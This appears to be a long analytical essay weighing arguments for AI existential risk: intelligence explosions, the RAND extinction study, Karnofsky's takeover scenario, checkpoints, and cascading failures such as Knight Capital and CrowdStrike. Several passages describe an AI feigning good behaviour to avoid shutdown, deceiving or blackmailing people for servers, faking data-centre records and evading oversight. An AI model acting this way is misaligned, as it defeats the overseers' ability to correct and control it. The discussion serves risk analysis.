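Suppose that, with staff and computing held fixed, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the amount of efficiency researchers add each month by *E*%. After one doubling, the next requires twice as large a gain, but researchers now make gains 2^*E* times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes *k* = 2^(1 − *E*) times as long. If *E* is 1.5, *k* is about 0.7. If *E* is below 1, *k* is above 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

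*E* has two parts. The first is how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones. This effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The second is the help more capable AI gives to research. An explosion requires the two parts together to exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on this. Efficiency has tripled each year, but the leading companies' staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled, so it has taken about three times the effort to triple efficiency. They estimate that tripling efficiency raises a model about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep up the pace with no extra people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, or raise it about 15% per point. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, which doesn't quite double productivity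 over seven points. If doubling the research effort at most doubles the pace of discovery, this corresponds to a *k* between 1 and about 1.3.

That result suggests that AI progress could not yet accelerate on its own, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If only that figure is changed, the threshold drops to about 7%, and AI would already have passed it. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold, companies are getting less progress for it than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and they think the 9% has been rising.

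The 9% rests on widely varying reports of how much AI helps engineers. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that AI made them roughly four times as productive. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR's November estimate of the speedup in development at Anthropic was about twofold. These figures cover different people and periods, but the gains shrink as the measure moves from lines of code towards progress, as one would expect if writing code was never the slowest part of research. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves or from their employees' impressions.

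Tests of the models give similarly mixed results. On tasks such as making a program run faster, models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on them, but they usually fail at complicated debugging. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to check and then gets stuck on the rest. If software uses half of what a chip can do, for example, better code can at most double its speed. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without improving nearly as much at other work.

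El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good proposed the idea, there had been "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement, and that people had thought up every major advance in AI design. Self-sustaining acceleration may still never have happened. But AI now does a substantial part of the work of building AI, so the absence of an explosion before 2026 is weaker evidence about the years ahead than it used to be.

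Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the charts may not show when self-improvement starts to compound. He borrows from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person. His ratio compares the research gain that AI passes on to its successors with the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements compound if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below. A company can make very fast progress with a ratio below 1 by spending more on computing. Its ratio can also rise above 1 while the acceleration is still too slight to notice. METR's finding of a doubled pace is therefore compatible with a ratio above or below 1.

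Burtsev's model also limits how fast an explosion could go, because developers have to build an improvement into a successor before it can help with further research. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, an initial gain can't double faster than about every ten months, however much computing the company buys. In the table's first row, by contrast, the twelfth doubling would take about a week. The ratio can also fall back below 1 as one approach to AI runs out of improvements, until somebody finds a new one. Companies learn from each other, so the industry as a whole can be above the threshold even if every company in it is below. Burtsev's numbers are illustrations, and nobody has yet measured the ratio for a real company.

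The Korea Times reports that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought see a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. They too assume that returns fall as software nears its limits.

The capability premise doesn't depend on an explosion, because AI could pass human ability gradually, as it did at chess. Even at *k* = 1.3, efficiency doubles three times in four years, and people can also add more chips and researchers. An explosion would shorten the time people have to notice that something is going wrong and respond.

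### Does a prediction need a mechanism?

When asked for a mechanism, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy. Someone playing a top chess engine can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could predict them all would play as well as the engine.

As the analogy suggests, a prediction can be sound even if no one knows the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they had seen it work in many patients. The chess prediction is just as sound because the rules are fixed, both sides start with the same pieces, and engines have repeatedly beaten strong players.

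No superintelligent machine has yet competed against humanity, but machines have overtaken people at particular tasks, such as Go and some kinds of mathematics. That record is a reason to expect machines to overtake people at more tasks, even if nobody can say how. It supports much less confidence about the outcome of a conflict, where the rules aren't fixed and the sides don't start level. Unequal starts matter even in chess, where the best engine would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only its king and pawns. In a conflict, people can also switch computers off, bring in allies or refuse to take part, and an AI might find unexpected moves of its own.

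Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, give the sceptics a different answer, arguing that not understanding how something might happen is no reason to avoid preparing for it. This is a fair defence of safety research, but it gives no reason to think the event is any more likely. Not knowing how it would happen also can't support the near certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

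Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has tried to supply the missing steps. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had meant an earlier scenario to go step by step to superintelligence but "basically chickened out"; *AI 2027* goes all the way. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely and gives critics something to call far-fetched, so a sceptic who asks for the exact moves is asking for too much. It is more reasonable to ask why AI should reach the necessary ability at all, since that can be answered without a detailed scenario.

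An answer of that kind would also give people something to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument or single text for them to respond to. But evidence could now count against at least the claim about self-improvement. If AI keeps getting more capable but each advance contributes too little to research to bring about the next, an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible.

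Idle Words describes how, before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could trust because they understood the nuclear reactions well. For AI, even the basic quantities are missing. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets companies spend on running AI models.

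## Would superhuman thinking be enough to kill everyone, and would it be needed?

A machine that thinks far better than any person could still be confined to a data centre. To kill everyone, it would have to learn facts it couldn't deduce, act in a world it couldn't fully predict, and get access to factories, laboratories or people willing to help. Sceptics argue that superhuman thinking isn't sufficient for extinction because these obstacles would stop the machine. Superhuman thinking is arguably not necessary either, because a great many AI systems of ordinary ability could do the same damage.

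### What thinking can't supply

In spring 1944, scientists at Los Alamos were designing a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had suspected that plutonium from a reactor might contain an unwanted form of the element that gives off stray neutrons, but nobody could calculate how many. Emilio Segrè measured the first samples and found far too many neutrons for the design to work, and the laboratory abandoned it that July. Some of the best physicists alive had needed a measurement to learn that the design would fail, and they couldn't make it until somebody had built a reactor.

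Better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed to find the right explanation. Suppose a million explanations are equally likely and each experiment answers one yes-or-no question. A scientist who tests the explanations one at a time needs about half a million experiments on average. A scientist who can design every experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs about 20, because 2^20 is just over a million. Even a smarter scientist can't get the average much below 20 without already knowing that some explanations are likelier than others. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, finding the answer still takes about 20 months.

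Chaotic systems set a different limit. In such a system, a tiny error in describing the present grows until it swamps the forecast. The weather is the standard example. If errors double every *T* days, a forecast stays useful for

*T* × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) days.

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since 2^10 is about a thousand and the errors would catch up after about ten doublings. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by about 40 days. Once the forecaster has a perfect model of the atmosphere, thinking harder about the same measurements doesn't improve the forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones, so beyond a certain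 point better measurements hardly help.

Small accidents can clearly have large effects on wars and elections, although nobody has measured a doubling time for either. A machine planning to take over the world years from now would have to plan around a great many such accidents.

The most obvious limit on superhuman thinking is that anything it designs still has to be built. By the end of 1945, the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. About 63% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and 21% to Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants produced the uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Even with a finished design in 1942, the government would still have had to build the plants.

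Those shares understate what thinking contributed, because engineers also had to invent the plants. A much better way to separate uranium would have made Oak Ridge far cheaper, but workers would still have had to build it. A superintelligence that wanted its own factories would also have to get them built, and it would not legally own any land.

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued from limits like these that AI's advantage over people would be largest at tasks with short horizons, such as writing a program, where feedback comes quickly. As the horizon gets longer, uncertainty grows and skill at processing information counts for less. They noted that company chiefs and politicians, whose decisions play out over years, score above average on cognitive tests but are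 not the top scorers. People will also have AI tools for short-term work, so an AI with a secret plan for the next decade would be competing against people who use those tools, and it might be only slightly better than them at long-term strategy.

### What an attacker needs

The main reply is that an attacker needs a decisive advantage over its opponents, not perfect foresight. Chaos limits how far ahead both sides can predict. If neither can see more than three weeks ahead, the side that reacts in seconds may do better than the side that has to confer before acting. Some fighter aircraft, for example, are too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided. A computer keeps them in the air by correcting the controls many times a second, without predicting gusts far in advance.

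A hostile AI also wouldn't need a ten-year plan to attack. It could behave well for years just to stay switched on, then act when a good opportunity came. It would need patience and the ability to recognise an opportunity, but it wouldn't have to predict when one would come. Barak and Edelman's point about tools still holds, provided that the tools keep serving the people who use them.

Some fields need little from the outside world. A mathematician can prove a theorem without a laboratory. Someone looking for flaws in a widely used program can run a copy on their own machine and try thousands of attacks, each of which succeeds or fails within seconds. The three limits therefore protect people least in software, which now controls a lot of machinery.

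Biology is harder to classify. Working out the shape of a single protein in a laboratory had often taken months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could determine them, but it had learned from around 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. It got much more out of those experiments than people had, and nobody knows how much more could be learned from existing data. The more there is to learn, the further a superintelligence could get before it had to wait for new laboratory results.

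### Persuasion and laboratory skill

An AI with no body or factories might persuade people to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how good current models are at changing people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with either an AI model or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

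The AI models moved people about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, while the debaters moved them 8.3 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They reached 9.7 points, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

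The result matters for the argument about superintelligence because the AI seems to have won by supplying more facts faster, with no sign of a deeper understanding of people. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. That result is little comfort, since an AI trying to persuade somebody would have no reason to slow down, and it could hold a million such conversations at once.

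But shifting a stranger's view of a policy by 13 points is much easier than persuading an engineer to help hide a weapons factory. The engineer can ask a colleague, call the police or just stop replying. An AI looking for accomplices could approach many people and would need only a few to agree, though anyone who refused could report it.

Laboratory skill is the other obvious gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. They attempted five tasks modelled on the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the workflow, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

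The models did well on written biology tests, but using them didn't make beginners competent in the laboratory. That supports the sceptics' claim that much practical knowledge isn't written down. However, the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed even a substantial benefit. It also tested novices, whereas a hostile AI might recruit or hire experienced people. Companies have since released much stronger models, which no comparable trial has tested.

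### What would it take to kill everyone?

In 2025, RAND examined whether an AI could physically kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would ever try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction unless everybody died.

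They considered nuclear war first and concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Hundreds of millions of people, or even billions, might still die.

Pathogens worried the RAND team more. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Leaving only 4,000 out of eight billion would mean killing 99.99995%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025),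 the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

The third method was to heat the planet. The team thought ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". However, the team couldn't see clearly what AI would contribute, and someone would have to hide an enormous chemical industry from every government on Earth.

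The report also considered combinations of threats. A pathogen wouldn't have to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people survived, and a small, scattered population might die out in the next natural disaster. These combinations make extinction easier than the three separate analyses suggest, but nobody has estimated by how much.

From the three cases, Vermeer's team drew up four things that an AI would need:

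- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that do the killing
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintain it were dead

Superhuman intelligence isn't on the list. The persuasion study suggests that existing models already have some of the third ability. The fourth depends mostly on robots, power stations and spare parts. Even an AI that didn't mind being destroyed would need it, because it would have to keep hunting survivors after the electricity grid had failed. A superintelligence might acquire all four abilities more easily than a weaker system, and perhaps nothing else could acquire them, but the study doesn't show that.

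Vermeer adds that none of these three scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, a system that merely malfunctions won't cause extinction in any of these ways, though this doesn't rule out slower routes to collapse.

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), a group that campaigns on such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study used the wrong threshold for danger. Conquerors rarely kill everybody. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the Germans bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. An AI could likewise take control after killing a tiny fraction of humanity, and would then have as long as it liked to decide what to do with the rest. The Observatory also sees no reason why an advanced AI should restrict itself to the three methods the RAND team considered.

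The objection about control is strong, because an AI that governed people could order some of them to build whatever it needed, so it wouldn't have to overcome all of RAND's obstacles at once. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and had soldiers to put on the streets. An AI would need a comparable force, made up of robots or human allies. And if it ruled through people, it would depend on them for as long as it ruled that way.

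A superintelligence might well find a weapon that nobody at RAND imagined. This possibility is hard to weigh because no evidence could count against an unspecified weapon, so it can't justify much confidence that one exists. A reader commenting on the Observatory's article made a similar complaint and asked for one concrete counterexample.

Vermeer calls extinction forecasts prophecies in a 2026 Los Angeles Times column, which concludes that AI "is not poised to extinguish humankind" and says that he and his colleagues thought the threats probably should be ruled out. His own article is more cautious about whether AI will one day kill everyone: "It is not absurd to say it could." His complaint about untestable assumptions also applies to very low estimates, because putting the risk at one in a million also requires many assumptions about how events will unfold.

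### Enough ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined an AI system that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take so much more computing than running one copy that the same computers could then run several hundred million copies for a year.

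Suppose that training an AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy at human speed takes 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. The computation used for training would then be enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on fewer.

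He compares the situation to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if none of the attackers were geniuses.

Karnofsky argues that switching the computers off might not work, because the AI copies could behave themselves until they had somewhere safe to run. They might pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or fake the records of a company's own data centre so that they seemed to be doing their jobs. By then, people might already have given AI control of robots and military drones because it was useful. He grants that there would probably be warning signs, but says that civil wars have them too and still break out quickly.

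The estimate of 300 million copies depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needs a hundred times as much, the number falls to three million, and developers have been getting better results by letting models use more computing on each problem. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author claims no special expertise, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubts that it depends on such large numbers. Three million copies capable of hacking around the clock would also be a serious problem. However, a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest.

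Karnofsky's argument relies more heavily on cooperation. He asks readers to assume that, "for some weird reason", AI systems worldwide coordinate against humanity, and he leaves the explanation for later essays. His reply to the idea that rival companies' AI systems would keep one another in check also depends on this assumption. If the systems don't cooperate, millions of them will help people catch the others, much as Barak and Edelman expect.

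Karnofsky's argument also doesn't quite show that superintelligence is unnecessary. He shows that no individual machine has to outthink the best humans, but his population of machines as a whole would outthink any human organisation that has ever existed. Bostrom counted a large enough group of minds working together as one form of superintelligence, so the capability premise would still have to be true of the group. By "defeat", Karnofsky means that people could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, so even if he is right, some of the outcomes leave people alive.

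Current systems are well short of what Karnofsky describes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged them unable to cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Competent humans already have most of these abilities, so Karnofsky could accept the list as it stands.

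### Would people stop it in time?

If an AI has to pass through many stages before it can kill everyone, people may be able to stop it at one of them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, calls these stages checkpoints. AI depends on people for electricity, raw materials, chips and repairs, so an AI that wanted to survive would have to keep people alive until machines could do everything from mining metals to running chip factories. That would take a long time, and at every major step people could see where things were heading and change their minds. Putting weapons under AI control would be another checkpoint, because a government would have to decide to do it.

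Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. When plants spread across the land in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, they changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three-quarters of all species, including many animals more intelligent than plants. This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence decides which species survive, but it isn't reassuring, because it means that something with no intelligence can cause a mass extinction.

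Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the checkpoints argument premise by premise and reply to it. They think the checkpoints would be nearly worthless once a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. Checkpoints before that stage would work only if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and then agreed to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, because new abilities have surprised developers before and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

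They are more convincing about the earlier checkpoints than about the later ones. Their account of what happens after a superintelligence appears mostly lists things that can be done through a computer. A machine could break into a bank and use the money to hire builders, but it couldn't build a chip factory by hacking alone. Richards and colleagues are right that a machine which killed everyone next year would soon run out of electricity. Dependence on people is therefore an obstacle to a quick extinction, even for a superintelligence.

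A machine's dependence on people protects them less well over time. Even while it needs people, it may not need all of them, and it doesn't have to let them make the decisions. Companies are trying to automate mines, warehouses and factories anyway to save money, so no single step would look like the moment when humanity gave up its last safeguard.

Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's short version of the checkpoints argument. His advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one." That advice is hard to fault, and Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with it, but they want a treaty because they don't trust everyone to follow it.

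A checkpoint is also useful only to people who are ready for it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants responded to an imagined robot insurgency. The participants concluded that much of a successful response would have to be in place before the crisis began. They wanted a detailed plan, tougher infrastructure and the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly. This gives some support to each side, since the participants thought preparation could work but did not think people could rely on improvising.

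### Multiplying the steps

Each of these obstacles adds a step to the argument for extinction, and the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose extinction requires that AI come to think well enough, acquire a hostile aim, gain control of physical systems, avoid being stopped, and carry on without people. If each step has a probability of 0.8, given the earlier ones, the probability that all five happen is 0.8^5, or 0.33. If each has a probability of 0.3, it is 0.002.

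Sceptics like this calculation because it can make any story look improbable if someone divides it into enough steps, but that is also its flaw. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him roughly an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong. However, a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at the fifth are better than even. Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

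The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI turns out to be extremely capable and each of the five steps has a probability of 0.9. In the other, it levels off and each has a probability of 0.1. Each step's average probability is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5^5, or about 3%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.1^5, which is about 30%. Multiplying the averages understates the risk about tenfold because the steps aren't independent, since how capable AI turns out to be affects all of them.

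Several routes can also lead to extinction. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 0.2%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2%. But the routes aren't independent either, because most of them need an AI with a hostile aim. If the probability of such an AI is 10%, the combined probability of the routes that need one can't exceed 10%, however many there are.

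None of this establishes which numbers to put in. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that published estimates of extinction risk are not "the result of a validated model or method", unlike almost every other numerical forecast that policymakers see. An estimate broken into five guesses is still a guess, but the breakdown can usefully show where two people disagree, such as when one is worried about hostile aims and the other is thinking about robots.

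A chain of steps can't be more likely than its least likely step, and this holds even when the estimates are rough. Someone who gives only a 5% chance that machines will ever run the mines, power stations and chip factories without people can't consistently give more than 5% to any route to extinction that requires this, even if they are certain that superintelligence is coming. That step is also easier to observe than the others, because an AI that could hide its aims would still struggle to hide an economy running without people.

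## How can AI that malfunctions do serious harm without outwitting anyone?

An opinion column on ITWeb, a South African technology site, argues that an unreliable AI system can cause major harm if people give it access and authority but too little oversight. How much harm it causes depends on how often it goes wrong, how widely people use it, and whether anyone notices in time.

### Small error rates and large numbers

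If AI systems around the world took a billion actions a day, such as sending payments or renewing prescriptions, and made one serious error per million actions, they would make 1,000 serious errors a day. If developers then cut the error rate to a tenth of that but people used AI a hundred times as much, the number would rise to 10,000 a day.

People make mistakes too, so a large total doesn't prove that AI is worse. If AI makes 1,000 serious errors in a billion actions and people would have made 5,000, AI has prevented 4,000. The AI's authority matters more than the number of errors, because an agent that controls the payment system could get a whole payroll wrong by misplacing a decimal point, while a clerk who makes the same mistake gets one payment wrong.

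Agents also have to get many steps right in a row. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows this chance for tasks of different lengths.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

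The table's figures are too pessimistic for agents that detect their own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them belongs in the second row. A task that simply fails may also do little harm, because someone can start again. An agent is dangerous when it goes wrong at step 40, doesn't detect the error, and takes another 60 steps on a false assumption, perhaps deleting files that it failed to copy.

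### One fault in many places

Suppose 1,000 firms each use AI to handle payments, and each firm's system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in a typical year, and the other 990 can take over their customers. If all the firms use the same model and every failure comes from one shared fault, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together. Both cases average ten failures a year, but when all the firms fail at once, none can take over the others' customers.

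Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. It is hard to anticipate because the firms with the shared fault would have an 82% chance of a perfect record after 20 years (0.99^20), so they would probably look safer than the firms with independent faults.

Firms can choose between models from several companies, but this protects them less if the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

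Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A firm that bought the Writer model as a backup for the Google model might have unknowingly bought a nearly identical model.

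Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people might well choose the same one. The study also measured whether models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they fail at the same moment. But it shows a problem with using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the markers accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and so overrated models weaker than themselves.

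They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job and each interviews its top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but a good applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other places to apply.

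Errors can also spread from one system to another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that very similar agents that trust one another may amplify mistakes. For example, if a purchasing agent orders 10,000 boxes instead of 100, a delivery agent may book the lorries and an accounting agent may move money to pay for the boxes, each acting correctly on the information it received.

### Accidents in complicated systems

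In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of why accidents happen even in carefully run systems. He argued that two properties together make accidents more or less inevitable. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling mistake there rarely spreads far.

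In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

Some accidents happen without any broken parts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, makes this point using the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The sensors in the landing legs gave a brief signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew such sensors could. The software registered this signal as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

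Trading programs can also do harm while following their instructions. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) attributes the fall to high-speed trading programs that were working as intended, trading quickly for profit. Many traders also stopped buying when prices became erratic, which was sensible for each of them but made the fall worse.

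AI agents can add to both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. They can add complexity because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do with the tools it can reach, and they can tighten coupling because they act faster than a person can follow. A company can loosen the coupling by making the agent wait for approval or by limiting its hourly spending, though this gives up some of the speed that made the agent useful.

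Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but rarely have disasters. His theory also gives no estimate of how often accidents will happen, so one that is bound to happen eventually could come next year or in a thousand years.

### Why people stop checking

People who review an AI system's work can catch many of its errors, but they tend to check less as the system improves. In *The valley of medium reliability*, Cook gives the example of satellite navigation. When it was poor, drivers treated its directions as suggestions. When it got a little better, they trusted it when they shouldn't have, which made it more dangerous. It has since improved enough to be less dangerous again.

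In a hypothetical example, three AI systems each make 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches 95% of the errors in the decisions that the reviewer checks.

| Errors the AI makes | Decisions the reviewer checks | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | 50 |
| 200 | a quarter | about 150 |
| 10 | none | 10 |

The middle system makes a fifth as many errors as the worst one, but three times as many get past the reviewers. Whether this happens in a real workplace depends on how quickly reviewers start to skim, which is reasonable after reading 200 correct decisions in a row.

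Whole organisations can relax in the same way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies an idea from a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. An organisation breaks a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and after enough repeats people see the breach as normal. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept the damage.

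The space shuttles had completed 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last one. Even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 38% (0.96^24). The record was therefore weak evidence that the shuttles were safe, and an AI company that skips a safety test two dozen times without an accident has equally weak evidence that skipping it is safe.

### Three cases

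In 2012, Knight Capital, then the largest trader in American shares, changed the software that sent its orders to the stock market. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no one checked. The old code on that server split large orders into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the large order. But engineers had moved the feature that kept count and had never retested the old code.

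When the market opened on 1 August, the server started sending orders and didn't stop. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, found that 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost around $460 million, four times its profit for the previous year. Advisor.ca reports that Knight didn't act on automatic emails that mentioned the error before trading began. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working.

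The mistake was so expensive because the system traded so fast. A person who misunderstood an order might have made a few bad trades before a colleague noticed. The damage ended when Knight stopped the system. Knight bore most of the loss itself, needed a rescue by investors, and merged with a rival the next year. A control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the fault almost immediately.

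The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July it sent out a routine update. According to SC Magazine UK, a new part of the software was set up for 21 pieces of data but received only 20. This update was the first to need the missing piece, so the software tried to read it from the wrong part of memory, and Windows crashed.

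A faulty CrowdStrike update affected more than 8 million computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Many crashed again every time they restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% were back online by 29 July. It helped that the fault hadn't destroyed any data, and that most of the world's computers didn't run CrowdStrike's software.

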